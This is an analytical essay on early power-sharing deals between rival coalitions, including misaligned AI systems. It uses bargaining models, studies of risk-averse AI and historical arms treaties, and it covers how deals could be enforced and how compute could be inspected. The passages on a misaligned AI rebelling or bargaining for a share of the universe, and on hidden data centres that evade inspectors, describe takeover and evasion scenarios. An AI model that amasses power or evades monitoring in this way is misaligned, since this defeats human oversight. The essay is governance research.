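A coalition gains from building up power before a merger because its weight in the merger rises with its power. Agreeing in advance on fixed shares that don't change with later power would remove this incentive, along with much of the reason to skip safety tests or attack a growing rival. But both sides have to prefer the deal to racing, and they save little if they make it after most of the race is over.

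The research group Forethought makes the most developed case for early deals in a March 2026 paper that mainly considers great powers. In its central example, the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Sharing while the winner is unknown

In Forethought's model, if there is no deal, one power ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning therefore has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0. A power that wins with probability p has an expected utility of 4p, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 10^(4p) units.

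At even odds, that is only 100 units. A deal needs just 200 of the 10,000 units to make both powers as well off as they would be in a race, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. The surplus is smaller when one power is ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
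| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Both powers would accept an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. At 99 percent, a deal is still possible, but the leader would insist on about 91 percent of everything.

Forethought also argues that the surplus will, on average, shrink over time. If both powers reason well from the same information, their estimate of the odds already includes every change they can foresee, so on average tomorrow's estimate will equal today's. But the surplus grows less when the odds move towards even than it shrinks when they move equally far in the other direction. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, which makes the surplus about 8,409 units. If that chance is equally likely to become 65 or 95 percent, the surplus will become 9,577 or 3,689, an average of 6,633. Forethought concludes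 that the powers should make a deal as early as possible, whatever the odds are now.

### What a delay costs

The surplus measures the gain from making a deal over never making one. Two sides that expect to merge eventually are choosing between an early deal and a later one, and the difference between those is much smaller. Suppose the odds are even today but will soon shift to 90–10 in favour of one side or the other. The table applies Forethought's utility function to each side's options. Each figure is the guaranteed amount that a side would consider as good as that option.

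| What the two sides do | Value to each side today |
|---|---|
| Agree now on equal shares | 5,000 |
| Wait for the shift, then split the surplus equally | 4,587 |
| Wait for the shift, then merge with shares strictly by power | 3,000 |
| Never agree | 100 |

The surplus falls by more than a third during the wait, but each side loses only about 8 percent if they later split what remains equally. They lose much more by waiting if the later merger divides influence strictly by power, because one of them will then get only a tenth. So the argument for an early deal is strongest if the sides doubt that they will ever merge, or expect such a division if they do.

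Forethought's argument also assumes that the odds change by chance, whereas in a build-up the two sides spend resources to change them. If two equal sides spend the same amount, the odds stay even. The surplus in the model then stays at 98 percent however much they spend, because the model fixes the prize at 10,000 units and doesn't subtract the spending.

A side that can improve its odds of winning may also want to do so before it makes a deal. How much it gains depends on how the sides divide the surplus. Raising its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent increases its share of the total from 50 to only 51 percent if they split the surplus equally, but to 59 percent under the Nash bargaining solution. With an equal split, a clear leader gains much more than an evenly matched side does. Raising its chance from 90 to 95 percent increases its share from 70 to 82 percent.

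### Insurance for sides that dislike risk

In Forethought's model, the only benefit of a deal is insurance. Each power gives up its chance of controlling everything so that it can't lose nearly everything. A paperclip maximiser whose utility is linear in resources has no use for this insurance. At even odds it values the race at about 5,000 units, so it would refuse any smaller share. Two such sides would gain nothing from a deal in the model, because the minimum shares they would accept add up to the whole stake.

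If only the aligned side is risk-averse, it would accept anything above 100 units, and its rival would accept anything above about 5,000. A deal is possible, but only the aligned side gets insurance from it, so the rival can demand well over half in return.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each additional unit of resources is worth less to them. It calculates that if a risk-neutral AI had a 50 percent chance of rebelling successfully, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept far less. In the paper's main example, it would prefer a 51 percent chance of receiving about $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling everything. Such an AI would have little reason to build up power to gain more weight in a merger, although it might still want enough to make sure it received its small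 share.

Today's models are less cautious than that. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble that was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times a given average. As the average rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of the expected payoff that models gave up for certainty rose from about 5 percent to about 15 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from nothing to about 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forethought's logarithmic utility would imply about 13 percent at every scale, so at the highest stakes Claude and Gemini chose roughly as the great powers in Forethought's model would.

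But in gambles for abstract tokens, successive OpenAI models moved from caution to almost perfect risk neutrality. GPT-5.6 didn't change its choices when told that its tokens would determine how many extra processors it received, while Opus 5 became more cautious when told the same. The choices were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not predict how models act as agents. Ten million dollars is also a tiny stake compared with a share of the distant future.

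Developers may be able to make models more risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models to act as if their instructions described a risk-averse character. On the main test, two Gemma models became nearly as cautious as models that were given such a description, but two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious in close cases, and all four showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Developers can train only the systems they control, so a misaligned side that already acts independently would have to agree to become satisfied with less.

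A risk-neutral AI can still be willing to accept a small share of the resources if it is weak. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned systems with at most about a 1 percent chance of taking over, and argues that deals with them don't necessarily require diminishing returns to resources. A risk-neutral system with a 1 percent chance should accept a little over 1 percent of the stake. The smallest share it would accept rises with its chance of success, so the aligned side has a reason to negotiate before such a system becomes powerful.

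### Saving the cost of the race

A deal also saves whatever the two sides would have spent on the race, so both can benefit even if neither dislikes risk. In the earlier example, only the aligned side takes safety precautions, and both sides value resources linearly, so neither gains anything just from having less risk. Racing for a stake of 100 leaves the aligned side with 16 and its rival with 36. Both would do better with any fixed share for the aligned side between 16 and 64. The width of this range is 48, the total that the two sides would otherwise spend.

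This gain shrinks as the race goes on, even if the odds never change. Suppose the sides begin to negotiate after each has spent half of the 24 it plans to spend:

| Already spent by each side | Fixed shares for the aligned side that both prefer to racing on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 to 64 |
| 12 | 28 to 52 |
| 24 | None; racing has already produced a 40–60 split |

The last row assumes that a war would destroy nothing. Forethought's advice to agree early therefore also applies to risk-neutral sides that spend resources to improve their odds of winning, because they can't recover what they have spent. If capable AI systems could settle instantly, as some people on LessWrong expect, they wouldn't have to spend anything on the race.

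### Who would rather wait

Forethought finds that if the two powers always split the surplus equally, the leader prefers to wait and the weaker power prefers to settle early rather than hope that its luck changes. The leader expects better terms later because its fallback improves on average as the odds vary, while the weaker power's share of the surplus shrinks faster than that power's own fallback improves.

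Forethought's answer is that the weaker power can offer the leader a larger share to settle now. In the example where the leader's chance is 80 percent and will become either 65 or 95 percent, the numbers are as follows:

| | Leader | Weaker power |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now and split the surplus equally | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| Value of waiting | 6,503 | 2,981 |
| Settle now on better terms for the leader | 6,750 | 3,250 |

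Both powers prefer the deal in the last row to waiting. But such a deal must give the leader between 6,503 and 7,019 units, a range of only about 5 percent of the total. If the powers disagree even slightly about the odds, they may not find a split they both accept. A leader that plans to spend resources on improving its odds will also want the weaker power to compensate it for the advantage it expects to gain.

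A long future can delay a deal even when the two sides are equally strong. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that would both gain from cooperating but prefer different deals. Neither benefits until one gives in. Caring about the future makes a deal easier to enforce, because a state that breaks it loses more. But it also makes a better deal worth more, so both states hold out longer.

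Suppose there are two possible deals. The first state receives x per year under the deal it prefers and y under the other, and the second state receives 1 minus that amount. Each year without a deal costs them c₁ and c₂. If r is the annual rate at which they discount the future and neither gives in at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 for every year without a deal. The states wait one year on average if they discount the future by 10 percent a year, and ten years if they discount it by 1 percent. Two coalitions bargaining over a permanent merger might be even more patient, since the shares will last as long as the successor does.

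The model may overstate the delay because it allows only two deals. Fearon notes that in models of bargaining, states usually agree immediately if they can offer any split and each knows how badly delay would hurt the other. Long delays can return when each state knows this only about itself, because holding out is a way to show that it can withstand delay. Two AI coalitions could divide the stake in many ways, so whether they would delay depends more on how well they can verify each other's claims.

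Fearon sees this kind of bargaining in the early Cold War. In June 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output." Dulles did not want to give up that advantage without getting enough in return, and was willing to pay for an arms race in the hope of better terms later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista thinks most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. The two governments also had trouble monitoring each other's weapons. So the memo doesn't establish that holding out for better terms prolonged the arms race.

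### The problem of the date

Suppose two coalitions agree to merge in a year and to set each one's share by how much power it has on that day. They have avoided a war, but until then they will keep racing for power and rushing to deploy untested systems.

Deadlines can be useful, though. Fearon describes how negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made their key concessions in 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let several such deadlines pass. A credible deadline may therefore get two coalitions to stop holding out, provided that their shares don't depend on how powerful they are on that day.

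Environmental regulators face the same problem when they hand out permits in proportion to past use, which is called grandfathering. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) shows in a model that firms which expect this rule pollute more, or extract more of a resource, before the market opens. The result is usually worse for the environment than if nobody had expected a market. When the European Union announced its carbon market in 2001, it planned to base the permits for 2005 on emissions from 2001 to 2004. Costello and Grainger suggest that this may have led firms to emit more in those years, though they do not measure the effect.

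A cut-off date in the past would avoid this, because nobody can change how much power they had last year. American fishery regulators announce control dates for the same purpose. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) set a control date of March 1, 2013, for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska, to discourage people from entering the fishery on speculation while officials decided whether to divide it into shares. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* gives a similar reason for a date announced in 1998.

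Such dates are not binding. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries) warns that regulators may choose a different date or none, and that they sometimes update old ones. A crew that expects an update still has some reason to catch more fish. In the basic model, if there is a 20 percent chance that power gained after the date will count, each coalition still spends 5 on a stake of 100, compared with 25 if that power were certain to count.

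Costello and Grainger doubt that past cut-off dates still work well for environmental markets. Firms have seen enough of these markets to expect new ones, so they may start racing before anyone announces a date. Regulators may also lack records of each firm's past activity. Both problems would affect AI coalitions. A coalition that expects someone to propose a cut-off eventually has a reason to be ahead when that happens. Past computing capacity might be fairly easy to reconstruct, but past research would not be.

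A past date also favours whoever was powerful at the time. People control nearly all of the world's resources today, so an early date would give almost nothing to a misaligned system that doesn't have any resources yet. In the example with safety costs, the misaligned side would race rather than accept less than 36 percent.

The table compares this approach with other ways of setting shares.

| What sets the shares | Reason to build up for a larger share | Main difficulty |
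|---|---|---|
| Power on a known future date | Strong until that date | The race uses up resources |
| Power on a past date | Weak, unless the date might change | Poor records; a newcomer may refuse |
| Equal shares | None | A strong leader may refuse |
| A measure that neither side can change | None | The sides must agree on the measure |
| Equal shares, minus a deduction for past build-up | None; building up lowers the share | The sides may hide their build-up |

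Equal shares are simple, and many leaders should accept them. In the basic model, a leader should accept if its chance of winning is below about 71 percent. In Forethought's model, the threshold is about 92 percent. But the two sides must decide who counts as a party. If every party gets the same share, an AI system could try to claim more by splitting itself into several parties, much as speculative entrants might buy boats to qualify for fishing quotas.

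A neutral measure is one that neither side can easily change before the merger. Two countries could use their populations, but a measure that applies equally to people and a paperclip maximiser is harder to find. The two sides could ask an arbiter to forecast once how a race for resources would have ended, but each would then have a reason to look as strong as possible before the forecast. And since every measure favours one side over the other, each may hold out for one that favours it.

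The deduction in the last row comes from Costello and Grainger, who call it reverse grandfathering. Every firm starts with the same number of permits and loses some for its past emissions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Benefits of Flipping Environmental Market Rules* (2023) reports that large power plants might use political pressure to block such a rule, so Costello and Grainger designed it to leave most firms better off than with no market. A coalition that has built up a great deal could do more than lobby against a deduction, since it might be able to win a war. It could also switch from visible data centres to secret research. Equal shares already remove the incentive to build up for a larger share, so a deduction would be useful mainly if the sides had other reasons to build up, such as defence.

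### Deals that expire

Before a merger is possible, two coalitions might prefer a temporary deal. Forethought suggests that the first agreement could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and commit both sides to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Fearon's model also predicts that states will agree faster on a shorter deal, since they have less to gain by holding out for better terms.

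If a deal on shares is temporary and the new shares will depend on each side's power when it expires, both sides have a reason to race for a stronger position. Forethought warns that the original deal might collapse as a result. The stronger side would also get better terms in the next deal, so both would lose much of the insurance that a permanent deal could have given them.

A postponement saves less the more patient the sides are. In the earlier example of a permanent merger, two sides that value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's would each want to spend 500 on the race. After a 20-year deal they would still want to spend 500, but that is worth 179 today, so the deal cuts the cost by 64 percent. At 99 percent, they would want to spend 2,500 after the deal, worth about 2,045 today, so the deal cuts the cost by only 18 percent. The saving would be smaller if they had to start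 building factories years before the deal ended.

The sides could avoid this by letting only some terms expire. For example, they could fix their shares permanently but review the rules on inspections or weapons every few years. Renegotiating those rules would revive the race only if new power could change the shares too.

Another approach is to limit what anyone can take before there is a deal. *How to make the future better* proposes restrictions on claiming resources in space, which could be temporary or take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. This would give the sides more time to negotiate. But a rule that takes effect at a threshold encourages the sides to claim resources before then. Even a ban already in force doesn't stop them from building the rockets and factories they would need once it ends.

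### Binding people before they understand the deal

The main objection to early deals, which Forethought takes seriously, is that people may sign away things whose value they don't yet understand. Selling something you have misjudged is a bad decision from the start, unlike buying insurance you never need, which is a reasonable decision with bad luck. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Many were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with enormous wealth.

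The aligned side could make a similar mistake by misjudging how much it will value extra resources. With logarithmic utility and even odds, it would gladly accept 1,000 of the 10,000 units, ten times the least it would take. If people later concluded that the last galaxy matters as much as the first, they would realise they had given up a chance worth 5,000 units for 1,000. This danger comes from the insurance part of the argument. The example with safety costs already assumes that resources have linear value, so a share within its range of 16 to 64 would not look foolish for this reason.

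A cautious aligned side could therefore refuse any share smaller than what it would expect to net from the race if it valued resources linearly. It could also agree on its share without first deciding how to use it. Forethought suggests limiting early deals to who owns what, and a merger could do the same by giving a fixed weight to whatever people want after further reflection. The aligned side would still have to trust the successor to find out what people want.

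Forethought proposes several other safeguards, but some of them would bring back the incentive to build up:

- **Tests of understanding:** Only parties that can show they understand a deal could make one. This leaves the fixed shares intact, but somebody has to set the test, and a rival might not wait for the aligned side to pass.
- **A cap:** Society could forbid people to commit more than, say, 10 percent of their future resources. If two coalitions fixed the division of only 10 percent of the stake and left the rest to a strict split by power, each would still spend 22.5 on the race instead of 25.
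- **A way to cancel bad deals:** Both parties could agree that a future AI model may void the deal if it finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms. If cancelling would lead to a split by power, the chance of it acts like the chance that regulators will change a control date.

The cap protects people well but does little to stop the race. A cancellation clause looks more promising if the arbiter considers only what the parties could have known when they signed. If a later change in power were a valid reason to cancel, the stronger side would have a motive to build up and an excuse to reopen the deal. The parties could weaken that motive further by agreeing to divide the stake equally after any cancellation, or by some other rule that ignores power.

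In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, commenters suggested postponing the difficult choices. One argued that some agents won't need specific deals in advance because, after enough reflection, they might compensate each other anyway, like an insurer that pays for a burnt house without having sold a policy. The commenter didn't object to early power-sharing deals as long as the parties agreed to follow the later arrangement if it worked.

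This would require the winner to share when it no longer has to. Some AI systems might reason that way, but unless a coalition can be sure its rival is one of them, it still has a reason to build up resources now.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposed that the United States and China jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". Another pointed out that this is essentially a values handshake. The proposal would avoid fixing the shares of two existing value systems, but the countries would have to agree on how the AI should work out what is good, and each might seek more power to influence that choice.

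A third commenter would prefer that the two countries agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. This would give people time to understand what they were dividing. But if the countries expected to negotiate shares based on their power afterwards, they would have the same reason to acquire chips and territory during the pause as before any other negotiation with a known date.

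## Making agreed shares hold as power shifts

A fixed share removes the motive to build up power only if both sides expect it to last. Suppose two coalitions agree on equal shares of a stake of 100, but both see a 40 percent chance that the deal will collapse and the stake will be divided according to power. In the basic model, each still spends 10 on building up power, compared with 25 without a deal.

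That spending can help cause the collapse. If war would leave 80 percent of the stake intact, a side with a 62.5 percent chance of winning could expect to get 50 percent of the original stake by fighting, the same as its share under the deal. If its chance of winning were any higher, it would do better to fight. A completed merger ends this danger because neither side keeps anything to fight with. Until then, something else has to hold the two sides to their shares. Forethought proposes several ways to do this in a deal between great powers, and AI coalitions could in principle use the same ones.

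### Growing in step

Forethought first suggests that the two sides grow at the same pace, so that the agreed balance never changes much. If one grows too fast or grabs resources outside the deal, the other retaliates. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation to give up a quick gain. Forethought compares this to the American and Soviet treaties on nuclear arsenals, which relied on satellites and inspectors.

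There may be little time to catch a breach. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total power, a side needs 1.67 times its rival's power to have a 62.5 percent chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 2, it needs only 1.29 times as much. Suppose two equally powerful sides agree to a standstill, but one secretly keeps doubling its computing power every six months, the rate in Gan's model. It would have 1.29 times its rival's power in just over two months and 1.67 times in about four and a half.

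A rival that discovers the breach late may be unable to catch up by building, so it might have to retaliate by destroying something. Forethought suggests each side could leave the other a way to disable its own systems. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they limited their missile defences, which kept both vulnerable. A 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues would have states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. But tools for such sabotage would also be useful for a first strike.

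Patience doesn't always help, either. It strengthens the threat of long retaliation, but it also makes a final victory more valuable, as in Skaperdas's model. Growing in step therefore works only while neither side could win outright, and Forethought worries that one side could secretly amass the technology to do so.

### AI systems that bind their makers

A threat to retaliate is weak if the side making it would have no reason to carry it out. Forethought suggests handing the decision to an AI system that would retaliate anyway. This resembles Dead Hand, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, but an AI system could answer a small breach with a small response.

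An AI system could also punish its own side for breaking the deal, but the penalty would have to be large. Suppose the stake is worth 100 and a war would destroy 20 of it. A side that was certain to win would get 80 by fighting, compared with 50 from an equal split, so the system would need the power to destroy more than 30 of that 80 to make breaking the deal unprofitable.

Either version works only if the rival can check what the system would do. Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements to check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz describe two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test exists for a neural network. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce conclusive evidence of what a model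 would do that experts would generally accept. Even if they could, the rival would also need to know that nobody had retrained or replaced the system after the inspection.

False alarms are another danger. A system with a 2 percent chance of retaliating by mistake each year would have about a one-in-three chance of doing so within 20 years. The aligned side also has reason to hesitate because it would have to build an AI that its makers could not overrule. Developers normally try to prevent that, and nobody could correct such a system if it turned out to be misaligned.

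### A jointly built enforcer

Two sides could instead jointly build a third force, commanded by AI systems that must uphold the deal. Forethought argues that a "world police" has never been feasible because everyone would fight to control any force strong enough to do the job. Jointly designed AI systems might be much harder to capture if both sides could verify the systems' motives and rule out tampering. This again requires a way to prove what an AI system will do.

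The enforcer would also have to keep growing. Suppose it joins whichever side is attacked, and war would again destroy 20 percent of the stake. If the aligned side has 80 units of power and its rival has 20, the enforcer needs at least 28 to make an attack by the aligned side unprofitable. If the aligned side grows to 200 units and its rival stays at 20, the enforcer needs at least 100. The side that is pulling ahead would have to contribute to this growth, and it has the most to gain from ending its contributions.

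An enforcer that both sides trust with that much force is close to the successor they would build in a merger. If they can build the enforcer, they can probably build the successor too, so the enforcer may not be available much before the merger.

### Merging functions and a joint laboratory

A slower approach is to combine functions both sides perform until neither can easily manage without the other. Forethought's example is the European Union, whose early members gradually merged their trade policy, competition regulation and, in many cases, currencies. One explicit aim was to make conflict between them less thinkable.

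Mutual dependence means both sides lose more if the deal breaks. If a break would destroy half the stake, neither side could gain by abandoning equal shares, even if it were certain to win a war. But one side may secretly keep spare capacity. A coalition with a hidden chip factory would lose less from a break than a rival that had closed its factories. Software is even easier to duplicate. A member can also leave merged institutions after decades, as the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020.

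Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, apply the same approach to AI research. They doubt that the United States and China would disarm, because advanced AI has enormous civilian uses. But because a model is only computer code, the leading country could easily share it with its rival, which would then catch up instantly. A country that merely promised to share, however, could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one.

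The proposed solution is to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and give the merged laboratory enough money, staff and computing power to stay ahead of all others. It would produce one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less of it could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

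The plan reduces the gain from cheating but doesn't remove it. A secret national laboratory could start from the joint laboratory's latest model, so it would need only a small improvement to get ahead. Each government would therefore still want to inspect the other's data centres. The plan also assumes that the countries control their AI systems. A misaligned coalition with equal access to a joint laboratory could try to shape the models its partner relied on.

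### Peace that needs no enforcer

Some agreements hold because neither side would gain by breaking them. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) studies when two sides would stay at peace without arms. Each side keeps everything it produces if they stay at peace, but if either attacks, the winner takes whatever is left of the contested output. The two sides choose their arms and decide on war or peace at the same moment. A side that expects peace buys no arms, so a rival could defeat it with almost no arms.

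Part of each side's output may be secure, meaning that a rival can't take it even by winning. Let σ be that part, and suppose war would leave a fraction β of everything. Attacking an unarmed rival pays unless a side already holds at least this fraction of the total:

β(1 − σ) / (1 − βσ)

Both sides must meet the condition, so unarmed peace is impossible when the required fraction is above one half. The table gives the minimum holding as a percentage of the total.

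| Output that is secure | War leaves 80% | War leaves 60% | War leaves 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 (impossible) | 60 (impossible) | 40 |
| Half | 67 (impossible) | 43 | 25 |
| Three quarters | 50 | 27 | 14 |

The poorer side is the more likely attacker, since it has more to take and less to lose. The richer side can sometimes keep the peace by giving away some of its wealth. Suppose half of all output is secure, war would leave 60 percent, and the sides hold 70 and 30. The poorer side would attack. If the richer side gives it 13, they hold 57 and 43, and neither wants to attack. The richer side is much better off with 57 than in a war both sides had armed for, which would be worth about 28.5 to it. Such a gift can't help when even equal holdings would be unstable.

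In a contest between AI coalitions, a winner might be able to take almost everything, as in the first row of the table. Unarmed peace is then stable only if war would destroy at least half the stake, the limit that Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas found. Better protection for each side's property would help, but only if a hostile AI system couldn't defeat it. Even where unarmed peace is stable, war remains a possible outcome in the model because a side that expects an attack will arm and fight, so the two sides have to communicate to settle on peace.

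In their March 2025 paper on trade, Garfinkel and Syropoulos model two countries that bargain again in a second period, using arms to back their demands. War ends trade, but the winner does not need to arm again. If war is destructive enough, peace is stable no matter how unequal the countries are, and large gains from trade can allow them to go without arms. If war is only moderately destructive, trade can still keep the peace when the countries' products differ enough.

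When the products are too similar for that, only armed peace is possible, and it lasts only if the countries are unequal enough. Equal countries arm most heavily, so each could save a lot by eliminating its rival. A much smaller country has too few resources to gain much from a war, and the larger one can keep its advantage while spending less on arms.

So equality helps two coalitions that leave their shares alone and do not arm, but if they expect to renegotiate under threat, they may be less safe than an unequal pair. Fixing the shares so that neither side can reopen them removes this problem, as long as both are content with what they hold.

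### The Washington naval ratios

In 1922, five naval powers fixed their relative strength in a treaty that had no enforcer. They wanted to stop a race to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then dominated naval war. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed basing the limits on existing strength. The table shows what each power could keep at first and the limit it would eventually have to meet. The figures come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

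| Power | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Eventual limit (tons) | Limit compared with the American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in accepting less because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, making it less of a threat in the Pacific. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which mattered because a fleet fights better near a base.

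The treaty led to real disarmament. The three largest navies had to scrap 70 capital ships, built or planned (30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese), according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Owners had six months to make these ships unfit for war and another year to finish scrapping them, usually by sinking them or breaking them up. Capital ships took years to build and were nearly impossible to hide, so a rival would have had plenty of time to notice a serious breach.

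Smaller warships were harder to agree on. Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and the dispute became so heated that negotiators dropped all limits on the number of smaller warships (Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, 2018). The treaty still capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches, and navies soon adopted this maximum as the standard design. The treaty also influenced the development of very large destroyers and submarines, according to the publisher's description of *Warships After Washington* (Pen and Sword Books).

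Some of this building would have happened anyway, because empires needed cruisers for patrols. But competition was serious enough that in 1930, eight years after the original treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan closed the gap by agreeing on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* describes.

The system ended because Japan no longer accepted its share and demanded equality with the United States and Britain, which refused. At the end of 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the battleship Yamato, almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Within five years of the treaty's end, Japan and the United States were at war.

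The treaty shows that rivals can hold to unequal shares for more than a decade if they can count the assets. But counting isn't enough to make a division permanent, because each power kept its shipyards and could legally leave. Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) anticipates a similar difficulty today. It argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that slows both countries.

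### What a limit on compute leaves out

A deal that limits computing hardware but not research could repeat the cruiser problem. Suppose two sides expect to receive shares strictly in proportion to their power, and each unit of spending on research adds half as much power as a unit spent on hardware. With no limits, each side spends 25 units on hardware. If a deal caps hardware spending at 5 units each, each side also spends 15 on research. The cap cuts each side's hardware spending by 20 units but its total spending by only 5.

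Research may also do more damage to such a deal than cruisers did to the naval treaty. A cruiser could only partly replace a battleship, whereas a better algorithm gets more out of every chip a side already has. If two coalitions have equal hardware but one's algorithms are three times as efficient, that coalition effectively has three times the computing power. With a decisiveness of 1, this gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, well above the 62.5 percent at which it might break an equal split.

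Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to close this gap by drafting an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. But inspectors can't count ideas, so they would have to rely on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only two of which include monitoring where AI researchers work.

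Territory is easier to include. The naval treaty's freeze on Pacific bases is a good model. Each coalition could agree not to occupy new sites on Earth or in orbit, and its rival could watch for construction and launches. If a deal omitted territory, a side could keep to its agreed share of hardware while occupying places that are easy to defend. Settlements far from Earth would be the hardest to check.

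### What inspectors can check in 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten divide controlling computing hardware into three parts: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres, and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is the easiest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. Monitoring known data centres is also manageable, because inspectors can insist on switching off chips if they can't tell what those chips are doing.

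Hidden data centres are the weak point. Satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can look like a hospital or an office building from above, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

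How much hidden chips matter depends on the deal. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about a million may, by one estimate, have no traceable owner. Suppose two coalitions each declared half of the rest and one secretly held the whole million. That coalition would have about 1.1 times its rival's hardware, well below the 1.67 times that would endanger an equal split.

A ban on large training runs is much easier to break. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass that limit in about three days. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, so inspectors have to look for ever smaller sites.

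Inspectors also need to know what a declared data centre is doing. They can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that would provide raw evidence of how a site uses its computing power, but the method isn't meant to find undeclared hardware.

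Engineers are now testing such tools in small trials, which are far from a working inspection system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that records network traffic on one rack of Nvidia chips so that inspectors can rerun the work and check it. A startup, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including the failures.

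Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, their presidents agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither agreement limits or divides anything. Also in November, Shih, Song and colleagues discussed three approaches to checking shared commitments and found that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

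The table applies this evidence to each device.

| Device | What the sides could use now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growing in step | Satellites, chip records and inspections of large sites | A way to measure secret research and find small sites |
| AI systems that bind their makers | Nothing that a rival could trust | Proof of what an AI system will do, and that nobody has changed it |
| Jointly built enforcer | Joint inspectors, but no force strong enough to stop either side | The same proof, and a force that grows with both sides |
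| Merging functions | Treaties and shared institutions | Political agreement, and a check on secret spares |
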